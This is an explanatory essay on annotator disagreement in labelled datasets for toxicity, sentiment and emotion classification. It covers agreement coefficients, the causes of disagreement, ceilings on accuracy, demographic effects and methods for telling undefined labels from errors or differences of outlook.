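# Annotator disagreement as evidence that labels are undefined on some inputs

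## What is a label, and when is it undefined?

Many AI systems learn from examples labelled by people, who are called annotators. A filter for abusive comments, for instance, learns from comments that annotators have marked as toxic or harmless, and its developers judge it by how often it gives the same answers. Annotators often disagree. The usual practice is to treat a disagreement as someone's mistake, on the assumption that every example has one right label. Some researchers conclude instead that certain examples have no right label, because the definition the annotators were applying does not determine one.

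Better annotators, or more of them, will help when a label is merely hard to get right, but when nothing makes one label correct, extra annotators only let us measure the disagreement more precisely.

### How a labelled dataset comes about

Suppose a developer wants a toxicity filter for a news site. She collects comments and writes a coding rule, which is the definition and instructions for annotators to follow. Her rule is to mark a comment as toxic if it insults a person or a group. Ten annotators read the comment "Anyone who still defends this man needs their head examined." Six mark it as toxic and four do not.

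Those shares, 0.6 and 0.4, are the comment's label distribution. Most projects do not keep it. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes majority voting as the most common, fastest and cheapest way to reduce several answers to one. The winning answer becomes the gold label, which is the label the developer records as correct. Civil Comments, a public dataset for toxicity classification, uses a cut-off of one half (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*), so a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic would count as toxic there too.

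The developer then splits the comments into a training set and a held-out test set. She trains the model on the first and scores it on the second by counting how many gold labels it reproduces. If the "head examined" comment is in the test set and the model labels it non-toxic, the model loses a point for giving the same answer as four of the ten annotators.

The gold label also depends on how many people she hired. Had she asked only three of the same ten, 40 of the 120 possible trios would have voted the comment non-toxic. With one annotator, the chance of a non-toxic label is four in ten, and no one would learn that annotators disagreed about the comment. Using one annotator per example was normal when Aroyo and Welty (2015) wrote *Truth Is a Lie*, which reports that projects often gave more than 90 percent of examples to a single annotator and had everyone label the small remainder to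 measure agreement.

### Measuring agreement

The plain percentage of agreement flatters annotators when one label is rare. Suppose that two annotators label 100 comments. Both mark 5 as toxic and both mark 85 as non-toxic. On the other 10 they differ, each calling toxic five comments that the other passed. Their raw agreement is 0.90. But each of them used "toxic" for 10 comments and "non-toxic" for 90, and two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the comments. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction, is the agreement achieved above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

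κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The lower figure is the fairer one for somebody building a filter, because the two annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 comments that at least one of them called toxic. But kappa also depends on the share of comments that are toxic. If the two had agreed on 45 toxic and 45 non-toxic comments and differed on the same 10, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different shares of toxic comments are therefore hard to compare.

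Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators per item, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others.

These coefficients each describe a whole dataset, so a developer cannot use them to tell which comments caused the disagreement, or why. For the "head examined" comment, she could count how many pairs of annotators agree. Ten annotators make 45 pairs, of which 21 agree, slightly fewer than expected if everyone had tossed a coin. This confirms that the split is wide but doesn't show what caused it.

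### Four explanations of one split

Annotators slip. They misread, get tired or press the wrong key. Slips alone are an unlikely explanation of six against four, at least if the annotators are competent. If each of them slips on one comment in twenty, independently of the rest, then four or more slips on the same comment will happen about once in a thousand comments. (A large dataset will contain some of these, and a comment that is easy to misread breaks the assumption of independence.)

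The annotators may also differ in a stable way. Some people hear "needs their head examined" as an insult and others hear ordinary grumbling. They would divide the same way next week and on similar comments.

Annotators may also disagree because they saw one sentence without the thread around it. "This man" might be a politician, or a football manager whose own fans are teasing each other. The text itself can be ambiguous, so two careful readers interpret it differently.

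The remaining possibility is that the coding rule has a gap. Suppose that all ten annotators read the whole thread, that nobody in it had defended the man, and that all ten regard the phrase as an insult. They still have to decide whether "anyone who still defends this man" is a group. The rule refers to "a person or a group" but doesn't specify whether people who merely share an opinion count as a group. Six annotators decide that they do, and four decide that they don't. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) regard such gaps as inevitable and say that annotators must therefore use their own judgement on some items.

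The format of the question can hide why annotators disagree. Annotators usually have to pick one option even when they think two are reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues include in their account of why ratings vary. A six-to-four split in favor of "toxic" could come from ten people with firm views or from ten who would have accepted either answer but had to choose. The developer also can't easily check how the four dissenters understood "group", because annotators rarely record which part of a coding rule they relied on, according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024).

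Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to count the causes. They took 2,574 English tweets on which five annotators had disagreed about offensiveness, and a linguist assigned each tweet its most probable cause of disagreement:

| Cause | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (the annotator's identity, beliefs and background) | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity of the text | 503 | 20% |
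| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | 12 | under 1% |

About 40 percent of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement. The figure for sloppiness is tiny, probably because the original labels went through strict quality control, and it may not be as low elsewhere. The large figure for subjectivity is less reliable because the linguist worked from the tweets and could only infer personal bias, mainly from whether the topic was divisive. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets and sometimes assigned different causes from the first (kappa was 0.591).

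More importantly for undefined labels, the scheme has no category for disagreement caused by the coding rule, although Sandri and colleagues list poorly written instructions among the reasons for disagreement. Any tweet that the rule failed to settle must have gone into another category, most likely subjectivity, so their count can't be used to estimate how common such tweets are.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that explaining disagreement by subjectivity is also circular. Researchers infer from disagreement that a task is subjective, then use its supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement to accept as plausible.

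### Undefined, or fixed but unknown?

A label is undefined when the coding rule, the input and all the relevant facts together do not settle which label is correct. The relevant facts include ones the annotators haven't seen. Suppose the "head examined" comment was a reply to a reader who had just defended the man. Then it insults a person and is toxic under the developer's rule. The label was fixed, but the annotators could not know it because nobody showed them the thread. In the other version of the story, the annotators have read everything and disagree only about the meaning of "group", so the label is undefined because no further fact about the comment would settle it.

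People can disagree just as much over labels that are fixed. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them matched the majority more than 89 percent of the time. They also cite a disagreement rate of over 50 percent in identifying Parkinson's disease, and some of that disagreement remained after group deliberation. Diagnostic categories have unclear edges too, but in most of these cases the patient presumably either had the condition or did not, whatever the panel thought. So disagreement does not prove that a label is undefined. Annotators may also agree on a label that is undefined, since those with similar habits may all fill a gap in the definition the same way.

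The closest published concept to this definition is "task indeterminacy", from *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024). They call a task indeterminate when some items have more than one correct response. This can happen because the instructions are ambiguous, with too little information to single out one interpretation, or vague, with no clear line between one answer and the other. In their example of ambiguity, annotators must decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch annotator may think of a wartime slur and answer yes. Guerdan and colleagues count both answers as correct because both are reasonable given what the annotators can see.

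The definition used here is stricter. Somebody wrote that sentence about a particular William, and knowing who wrote it and why would probably settle the label, so it is fixed but unknown. Vague instructions come much closer to producing undefined labels, and there is a philosophical literature on how to understand vagueness.

Whether a comment's label is undefined depends on the coding rule, so the question makes sense only when the rule is named. If the developer adds the sentence "people who share an opinion count as a group" to the rule, the "head examined" comment becomes toxic even though its text is the same.

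Röttger and colleagues tested how much a detailed rule can increase agreement. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and had a raw agreement of 73.9 percent and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The second group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using a detailed coding rule, and had an agreement of 93.7 percent and a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and had an agreement of 72.5 percent and a kappa of 0.15. The first and third groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their annotators, which suggests that people given only a short definition fall back on their own views.

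The result shows that the disagreement was not a fixed property of the posts. It does not establish that many labels were undefined under the short definition and few under the detailed rule. The short definition may have settled some of those posts, with the annotators applying it badly until the detailed rule helped them.

A rule can settle more cases without being better. Aroyo and Welty complain that ever more precise instructions remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force annotators into choices they may not believe. They cite a coding rule that treats geographic relations as static, so that a sentence stating that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" places her in the capital. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a cruder rule, under which a comment is derogatory exactly when it contains a word from a fixed list, so every label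 is defined but the labels are worthless if the list is bad.

The first group in the Röttger experiment was asked for personal feelings, so each annotator's correct answer was her own. A six-to-four split then accurately reports how ten people feel. The comment has no single correct label only because the question was about each annotator's feelings.

### How the view of disagreement changed

One version of the older view comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's rate of error in patient records even when the patient's true response is unavailable. Many later methods are based on theirs. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on annotator disagreement, explain that these models assume each item has one hidden true label and treat differences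 between annotators' answers and that label as noise. That assumption is sensible for a patient's record. Given the "head examined" comment, such a model would weigh the six annotators against the four by their estimated error rates and return a probability that the comment is toxic, but it has no output that means "neither label is correct".

Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption that every sentence has one correct label. They asked annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. One sentence stated that gadolinium agents, used for patients with severe renal failure, "show signs of" a fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". The two relations have distinct definitions, yet most experts could not tell from the sentence which one applied. This is a good candidate for an undefined label, because the question was what the sentence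 expresses, and more medical knowledge would not answer that. Nobody disagreed on a plainer sentence about antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, which is evidence against general carelessness.

Aroyo and Welty also claimed that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement. Their examples do not support so broad a claim. For instance, nothing in the typhus sentence suggests that it lacks a right label.

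*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the phenomenon its present name, which refers to plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank accepts that assuming a single truth makes sense for a question like whether an image contains a bird, but thinks it rarely does for a question like whether a comment is toxic. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct. The term covers more than undefined labels, since it also includes variation that arises when annotators are unsure about a fixed fact.

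Perspectivism, which took shape in the same years, is a view about how to handle the variation. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak form from a strong one. A weak perspectivist gathers many judgements of the "head examined" comment but may still reduce them to one label. A strong perspectivist keeps the six-to-four split through training and testing, for instance by training on the label distribution. A developer can take either approach to represent people's differing outlooks, without believing that any label is undefined.

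In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) go further. "Sometimes, there is no ground truth," they write, either because the task is underspecified or because reasonable people who fully understand it may still hold different opinions. The first reason fits the annotators who could not tell what counts as a group. The second fits people who know what the developer means by "group" but disagree about whether the remark is an insult. In that case, the label is undefined only if her rule, properly understood, says too little about insults to make one side wrong.

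## How much do people disagree about toxicity and sentiment, and is it systematic?

When five people rate the same online comment for toxicity, they usually don't all agree. How much this tells us depends on which comments the researchers picked and what they asked. It also depends on whether the disagreement was predictable, because predictable disagreement is hard to attribute to carelessness.

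### Toxicity

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest measurements of this disagreement. Annotators in the United States, 17,280 in total, were recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings, and all five were identical for only 15 percent of comments. Just over half of the comments had a median rating of "not at all toxic", and even there, all five annotators agreed on only 28 percent.

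These figures overstate how much people disagree about ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately collected divisive ones. In a pilot, they used the Perspective API, a classifier that scores a text by how likely readers are to find it toxic. Annotators agreed 90 percent of the time on comments scoring below 0.1, but only about 65 percent of the time on comments scoring 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7 to 0.8. The final dataset takes 35 percent of its comments from those two divisive ranges and 5 percent from the lowest range. Five identical ratings on a five-point scale is also a demanding standard. If each annotator independently had a one-in-five chance of choosing a neighboring point, all five would match on only a third of comments.

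The wording also encouraged disagreement. In an earlier pilot, the researchers had compared "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic", and they chose "toxic" because people interpreted it most broadly. Their annotators were therefore in a similar position to the group in the Röttger experiment who reported their personal feelings.

Kumar and colleagues measured disagreement by numbering the scale from 0 to 4 and calculating the variance of each comment's five ratings. The variance ranges from 0, when all five ratings are identical, to 4.8, when two annotators choose one end of the scale and three choose the other. It was 3.0 or more for 7.5 percent of comments, which the researchers call widespread disagreement. But four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "extremely toxic" have a variance of 3.2, so some of these comments may have had a single dissenter, who might have pressed the wrong key.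 Five ratings are too few to tell a lone dissenter from a sizeable minority. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, is better suited to that because dozens of annotators with known demographic backgrounds judged the safety of each conversation with a chatbot.

Annotators who agreed that a comment was toxic often disagreed about why. They could tick any of five reasons (insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexual harassment), and all five annotators ticked the same set for 0.4 percent of the comments they had unanimously called toxic. Annotators can therefore agree unanimously on a gold label while having different ideas of what it means.

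Annotators who have experience with subjective data still disagree about toxicity. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (2023), Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues gave 50 comments to two small pools of annotators who specialized in such data. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.27 in the pool with at least five years' experience and 0.40 in the pool with one year. The same people agreed much better about profanity, at 0.59 and 0.81, so they were evidently able to label consistently when the question was narrower.

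None of these studies asked the annotators themselves to explain their disagreements afterwards. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, did. For their dataset of Reddit threads, three annotators per language read each comment in its thread and answered a series of questions about what it implied. The English annotators, who were experts, then went back over their disagreements. They corrected any errors they noticed and sorted the rest by source:

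- An orthogonal disagreement is one in which the different answers are all correct at once.
- A subjective disagreement comes from a difference in perspective, usually a different interpretation of the comment, and each annotator accepts that the other's answer rests on a valid understanding of both the comment and the coding rule.
- A disjunct disagreement is one they could not explain in any of these ways.

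The table gives the share of comments in each category for four of the eight questions they analyzed. (Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

| | Who the claim is about | Positive or negative | Kind of claim | Time it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the start | 68% | 55% | 38% | 34% |
| Error | 6% | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Orthogonal | 11% | 0% | 23% | 34% |
| Subjective | 13% | 4% | 15% | 19% |
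| Disjunct | 2% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| More than one source | 0% | 10% | 4% | 4% |

Orthogonal disagreements arose because the annotators had to choose one main implication per comment. One comment discussed both the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and President Erdogan's politics. One annotator recorded a claim about harm to Muslim Turks, while the other two recorded claims about the conduct of Erdogan or his government. All three were right, but a dataset that kept only the final answers would show a two-to-one split.

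Errors alone account for nearly half of the disagreements about whether a claim was positive or negative, but only 6 percent of those about time. Sandri and colleagues blamed sloppiness for under 1 percent of the tweets that annotators disagreed on. The contrast suggests that an outside linguist may miss mistakes that annotators can recognize in their own work.

The ToxiREX figures cover only 47 comments, which Schouten and colleagues chose because the annotators had already agreed that they were toxic and had a toxic implication. So we can't use the shares to explain why people disagree about toxicity itself, on which the English annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.35. The annotators were also judging their own work, and may have found it more comfortable to call a colleague's answer valid than wrong. The subjective category does come close to describing an undefined label, since two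 people who understand the coding rule give different answers and neither can fault the other. But it would also include comments whose author had one meaning in mind that the annotators could not work out.

### Sentiment and emotion

Sentiment analysis sorts text by the attitude or feeling it expresses. In *Sentiment Analysis*, Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) had five annotators label each of 7,026 tweets as "objective" (no sentiment), "positive", "negative" or "complicated". All five agreed on 34.4 percent of the tweets, exactly four on 29.7 percent, and exactly three on 28.0 percent. The remaining 7.9 percent had no majority label.

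The disagreement seems to have been concentrated on particular tweets, because there were more close splits than independent slips would produce. Annotators had to get at least 80 percent of hidden test questions right. If they were all exactly 80 percent accurate and slipped independently, five of them would agree on the right answer for about a third of tweets, which is close to what happened. But four-to-one splits would also be about twice as common as three-to-two splits, and the two were almost equally common.

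The coding rule recommended the "complicated" label for such tweets, whose sentiment was ambiguous, mixed, or open to both a positive and a negative interpretation. Annotators hardly used it. A majority chose it for 62 tweets, 0.9 percent of the total, and the choice was unanimous for only one, which called the iPhone 6s "so big and hard to use but I still like it". Annotators tended to label merely ambiguous tweets positive or negative, though they recognized mixed feelings when the author spelled them out.

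One tweet reads "i am really missing the food my family makes rn" (right now). Two annotators called it positive, two negative and one objective. Nobody chose "complicated", although the coding rule arguably made that the correct label. An annotator who sees only one interpretation has no reason to think the tweet is ambiguous, and the ambiguity shows up only when several people's answers are compared. So the five annotators may have disagreed even though the tweet had a defined label.

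Other researchers had often discarded tweets like this one. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues cite a dataset whose makers dropped 794 of 3,000 tweets because the annotators were not unanimous. A model will score better on the tweets that remain, but in actual use it must classify the difficult ones too. Averaging the labels can hide the disagreement. Under the scheme of one well-known competition, two votes for "strongly positive", two for "strongly negative" and one for "neutral" would produce a gold label of "neutral", the same as for a tweet that every annotator labeled neutral.

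*Mawqif-XT* (2026) found that when annotators disagreed about the sentiment of Arabic tweets, they were usually split between neutral and either positive or negative. They mainly disagreed about whether a tweet expressed enough feeling to count, and less often about whether the feeling was positive or negative.

Agreement is lower still when people have to name specific emotions. In GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,011 Reddit comments, three to five annotators labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that all the annotators chose the same emotion for 13.6 percent of the texts. On 6.3 percent, no two annotators shared any label. Annotators partly agreed on the other 80.0 percent.

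Full agreement is rare partly because the list of labels is long. If one annotator chooses "annoyance" and another chooses "disapproval", they count as disagreeing, even though they may have understood the author in almost the same way. The middle category is also very wide, since it includes both texts on which four of the five annotators share a label and texts on which only two do. The 6.3 percent is more informative, because no two annotators shared a label on those texts.

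### From disagreement to a ceiling on accuracy

If annotators disagree about an item, no single answer can match all of them, so researchers have used disagreement to estimate the best accuracy any model could achieve on a dataset. In an early example based on more than 1.6 million labelled tweets, *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit on a classifier's performance.

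That limit is too low. Six of ten annotators called the "head examined" comment toxic. If the wider population of annotators divides in the same proportion, two annotators drawn at random will agree about the comment 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but a model that always calls it toxic will agree with a random annotator 60 percent of the time.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, therefore starts from the most popular label. If p(y) is the share of annotators who would give an item the label y, the lowest possible error on that item is

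e = 1 − max p(y)

The lowest possible error on the "head examined" comment is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose the test set contains two other comments, a plain threat that everyone calls toxic and a mildly sarcastic remark that nine in ten people call harmless. Their lowest possible errors are 0 and 0.1. The average over the three comments is about 0.17, so no model can be expected to score above 83 percent.

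This ceiling applies when each answer is compared with the label of one annotator drawn at random. If the developer instead uses the majority vote of the whole population as her gold label, a model could score 100 percent on the three comments, and her scores would not show that annotators disagreed.

In practice nobody knows the true shares, and estimates from small panels are misleading. If only three people label the "head examined" comment, they will be unanimous 28 percent of the time, and the estimated error will be 0. Otherwise they will split two to one, and the estimate will be one third. The average estimate is 0.24, well below the true value of 0.4. This bias is a serious problem in GoEmotions, which has an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Slips raise the estimate instead, because they add disagreement that better annotators would have avoided.

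Inoshita corrected for these problems in several ways and got very different results. With the emotions merged into seven groups, a representative classifier had an error of 0.388. He estimated the lowest possible error at 0.258 using the observed shares uncorrected, and at 0.391 with a standard correction for small panels. By the second estimate, the classifier appears to have no room for improvement. Across all the methods, the share of its error that no model could remove ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. A share above 1 is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a sign that the estimate is flawed. The only claim he considers safe is that at least about 33 percent of the error is irreducible.

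Inoshita acknowledges that the ceiling holds only for a particular population of annotators, coding rule, set of labels and amount of context. A more precise coding rule or showing annotators the rest of the thread could raise the ceiling, so "irreducible" is a strong word for this error, which doesn't prove that a label is undefined.

### What makes disagreement systematic

The ceiling also applies only if the model has no information about the person whose label it has to match. Suppose the same four annotators always label remarks like "needs their head examined" non-toxic, while the other six always label them toxic. A model given each annotator's identity could match every label on these remarks.

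Here, disagreement counts as systematic to the extent that it can be predicted. Some of it might be predictable from the annotator, if certain people are stricter than others about everything. Some might be predictable from the item, if certain comments divide almost any panel. It can also depend on both, when a person is strict about one kind of comment and lenient about another.

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each of an annotator's traits changes the odds that they will call a randomly chosen comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed it, perhaps because they had become used to worse. People who thought toxic content was very frequently a problem had odds 1.13 times those of people who saw no problem, and people for whom religion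 was very important had odds 1.84 times those of people for whom it was unimportant. Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did conservatives and liberals.

The annotators reported their experiences of harassment only after rating the comments, which may have affected their answers. But *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* gives some independent support to the idea that people have stable standards. It found that annotators who saw a tweet twice nearly always agreed with themselves more than with each other.

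Disagreement also varies by item, and a model can partly predict it from the text alone. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to do this on three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language, one of them from Kumar and colleagues. Predicted and actual variance in the ratings correlated moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.45. These figures probably understate how much disagreement depends on the item, because a variance calculated from four or five ratings depends largely on chance. The correlations were highest on the dataset with the most annotators per item, about eleven, although the three datasets also differ in other ways.

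The models did worst on the items that divided annotators most sharply. On a scale from 0 (no opposition) to 1 (half at each extreme), they predicted scores of only around 0.4 for the most polarized items. Such items were rare in the training data, and a few may have extreme scores because of annotators' mistakes. Zhang and Çöltekin also point out that the disagreement may come from annotators' beliefs, which can't be seen in the text. One comment in their data condemns men who use insulting words for their girlfriends, and repeats those words. Three annotators rated it inoffensive and two offensive. It is possible to tell from the text that annotators might disagree, but predicting who will take which side requires knowing something about them.

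In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) show how ratings depend on the annotator and the post together. In their first study, 641 people completed questionnaires about their beliefs and rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who thought hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals to the anti-Black posts and higher ratings to the posts in African American English.

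Those conservative annotators were more lenient about one set of posts and harsher about another, so no single measure of strictness could describe them. This may also explain why Kumar and colleagues found no difference between conservatives and liberals. They estimated the odds for a random comment, and opposite effects on different kinds of comment can cancel out.

### How far does group membership predict a person's labels?

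Studies of demographic groups have found many differences in average ratings. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on toxicity, lists effects of nationality, first language, age, education and race. Group averages can differ even when a person's group is a poor predictor of their ratings, so these differences don't show that members of a group rate alike.

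In the Kumar study, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ annotators as for otherwise similar annotators. If the other annotators call a comment toxic 30 percent of the time, LGBTQ+ annotators will do so about 41 percent of the time. That difference matters when a developer decides whom to hire, since it could change her gold labels. But her best guess at how one particular annotator will label the comment is "not toxic", whether or not that annotator is LGBTQ+.

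The racial difference in the first study by Sap and colleagues was smaller. On average, Black annotators rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators rated it 3.59. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random Black annotator would give a higher average than a random white annotator about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if race made no difference.

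Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their race did. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts (the square of 0.57), and political leaning accounts for about a fifth. These figures are for each person's average over five posts, which is easier to predict than a single rating. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people per post to imitate an ordinary labelling project. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Sap and colleagues do not list race or political leaning among the significant or nearly significant associations in that study.

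A more direct test is whether people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. Dutta and colleagues ran this test on three pools of annotators who had labelled comments from Civil Comments: one LGBTQ, one African American, and a control pool that was neither. Agreement on toxicity within the pools was 0.27, 0.20 and 0.24 respectively, and agreement between members of different pools ranged from 0.18 to 0.21. Agreement was low everywhere, and only about a fifth lower between pools than within them. If each group had a shared outlook that drove its labels, agreement should have been high within pools and much lower between them.

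Kumar and colleagues got a similar result by adjusting the threshold above which a Perspective API score counts as toxic. Choosing a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22 percent on average, while choosing one for each person improved it by 86 percent. Each person had rated only 20 comments, so the individual thresholds are rough, but the gap is large. Inoshita and colleagues report that Orlikowski and colleagues also concluded in 2023 that group demographics alone do not explain individual variation. A developer who wants to predict how somebody will label the "head examined" comment would probably learn more from that person's labels on other comments than from their demographics.

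## How can an undefined label be told from an error or a difference of outlook?

Most datasets contain at most one label per annotator for each example. A developer with ten such labels for a comment can see that her annotators split six to four, but not whether any of them would give the same answer again.

### Asking the same person twice

Suppose that annotator *a* calls a particular comment toxic with probability p_a. Someone with a firm opinion has a p_a of 0 or 1, and someone who guesses has a p_a of 0.5. If we write 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "non-toxic", pick an annotator at random and record one label, the variance of that label is

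mean of p_a(1 − p_a) + variance of p_a across annotators

The mean of p_a(1 − p_a) is the within-person part, which measures how much individual annotators waver. The variance of p_a is the between-person part, which measures how much annotators differ in what they tend to answer.

Suppose two comments each split ten annotators five to five. On the first comment, five annotators have a p_a of 1 and five have a p_a of 0. Each would always give the same label, so the within-person part is 0. Every p_a is 0.5 away from the average of 0.5, so the between-person part is 0.5² = 0.25. On the second comment, all ten annotators guess, so each has a p_a of 0.5. The within-person part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the between-person part is 0. The total is 0.25 for both comments, and nothing calculated from a single round of labels on them, including an agreement coefficient, can distinguish the two cases.

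A second round can. All ten annotators in the fixed camps repeat their answers. Only about five of the guessers do, and the chance that all ten of them do is 1 in 1,024. In general, an annotator changes her answer between rounds with probability 2p_a(1 − p_a), so the within-person part is half the share of annotators who change. Suppose two of the ten annotators changed their answer about the "head examined" comment. The within-person part would be about 0.10. The total variance for a six-to-four split is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves about 0.14 for lasting differences between the annotators. (Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, so in practice a developer would pool many comments.)

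Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to classifiers in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They estimated how often annotators give the same label when asked again, used this to infer each annotator's stable opinion, and compared the classifier's predictions with those individual opinions instead of a single gold label. On a comment toxicity task, the classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so guessing would score 0.5. Because Gordon and colleagues had already tried to remove annotators' inconsistency, much of the drop must come from people who consistently disagree with the majority.

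Repeat labels show whether disagreement is stable, but not whether a label is undefined. Stable disagreement could arise because annotators have different outlooks, because some of them missed the same sentence in the coding rule and repeat the mistake, or because the rule has a gap that each annotator habitually fills in one way. Guessing is just as hard to interpret. Annotators may guess because they are tired, because they lack a fact that would settle the label, or because they have noticed that the rule doesn't cover the comment and see no reason to prefer either answer. Annotators who remember their first answers will also look more consistent than they are.

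### Separating unreliable annotators from real groups

Annotators usually label many comments, even if they label each one only once, and their other labels help to show who is unreliable. Models in the tradition of Dawid and Skene use this information, but they treat frequent disagreement with the consensus as a sign of incompetence, so a minority whose members consistently see things differently will look like bad annotators.

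Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to avoid this in *NUTMEG* by allowing each group of annotators its own correct label. The developer must first assign every annotator to a group. In the model, an annotator gives her group's correct answer with a certain probability, which represents her competence. Otherwise she "spams", meaning she picks an answer at random according to her own habits. Ivey and colleagues use "spam" for any departure from the group's answer, including an honest mistake. The model uses the observed labels to estimate each annotator's competence and each group's answer to each item.

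Suppose the six annotators who called the "head examined" comment toxic all belong to one group, and the four who disagreed belong to another. If both groups have otherwise been reliable, the model will probably return two labels, "toxic" for the first group and "non-toxic" for the second. If the four are instead scattered across both groups, the model will tend to count them as spamming.

Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They simulated 150 annotators, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often annotators spammed, and kept five labels per item. The model's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct label for everyone. The model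 also recovered most of the minority's labels. The conventional methods got more of these labels wrong as the groups disagreed more often.

The model was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because there was so little data from the minority. With five labels per item and a minority of 20 percent, about three quarters of items have at most one label from the minority, and a lone dissenting label could be spam or the group's real opinion. The model also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did.

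The simulation matches the model's main assumption, that members of a group all give the same answer when they try, but real groups are less uniform. Dutta and colleagues found only slightly more agreement about toxicity within their demographic pools than between them, so the model would treat a lot of sincere disagreement as spam. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group annotators by how they label. That would fit the evidence better, but people who misread the coding rule in the same way might then form a group with its own "correct" label. The model also cannot represent an undefined label, because it assumes every group has a correct label for every item.

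### Checking annotators' reasons

A label doesn't show why an annotator chose it, so some researchers also ask for reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for VariErr, a dataset they released in 2024. Each of its 500 items is a pair of statements, and the annotator decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, given "A man is asleep on a bench" and "A man is outdoors", one annotator might answer that the second follows because benches are usually outside. Another might answer that it doesn't, because stations and museums have benches too.

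Four annotators labelled every item and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. If an annotator rejects her own earlier label, it was probably an error. If the annotators accept explanations for two different labels on the same item, both labels are at least defensible.

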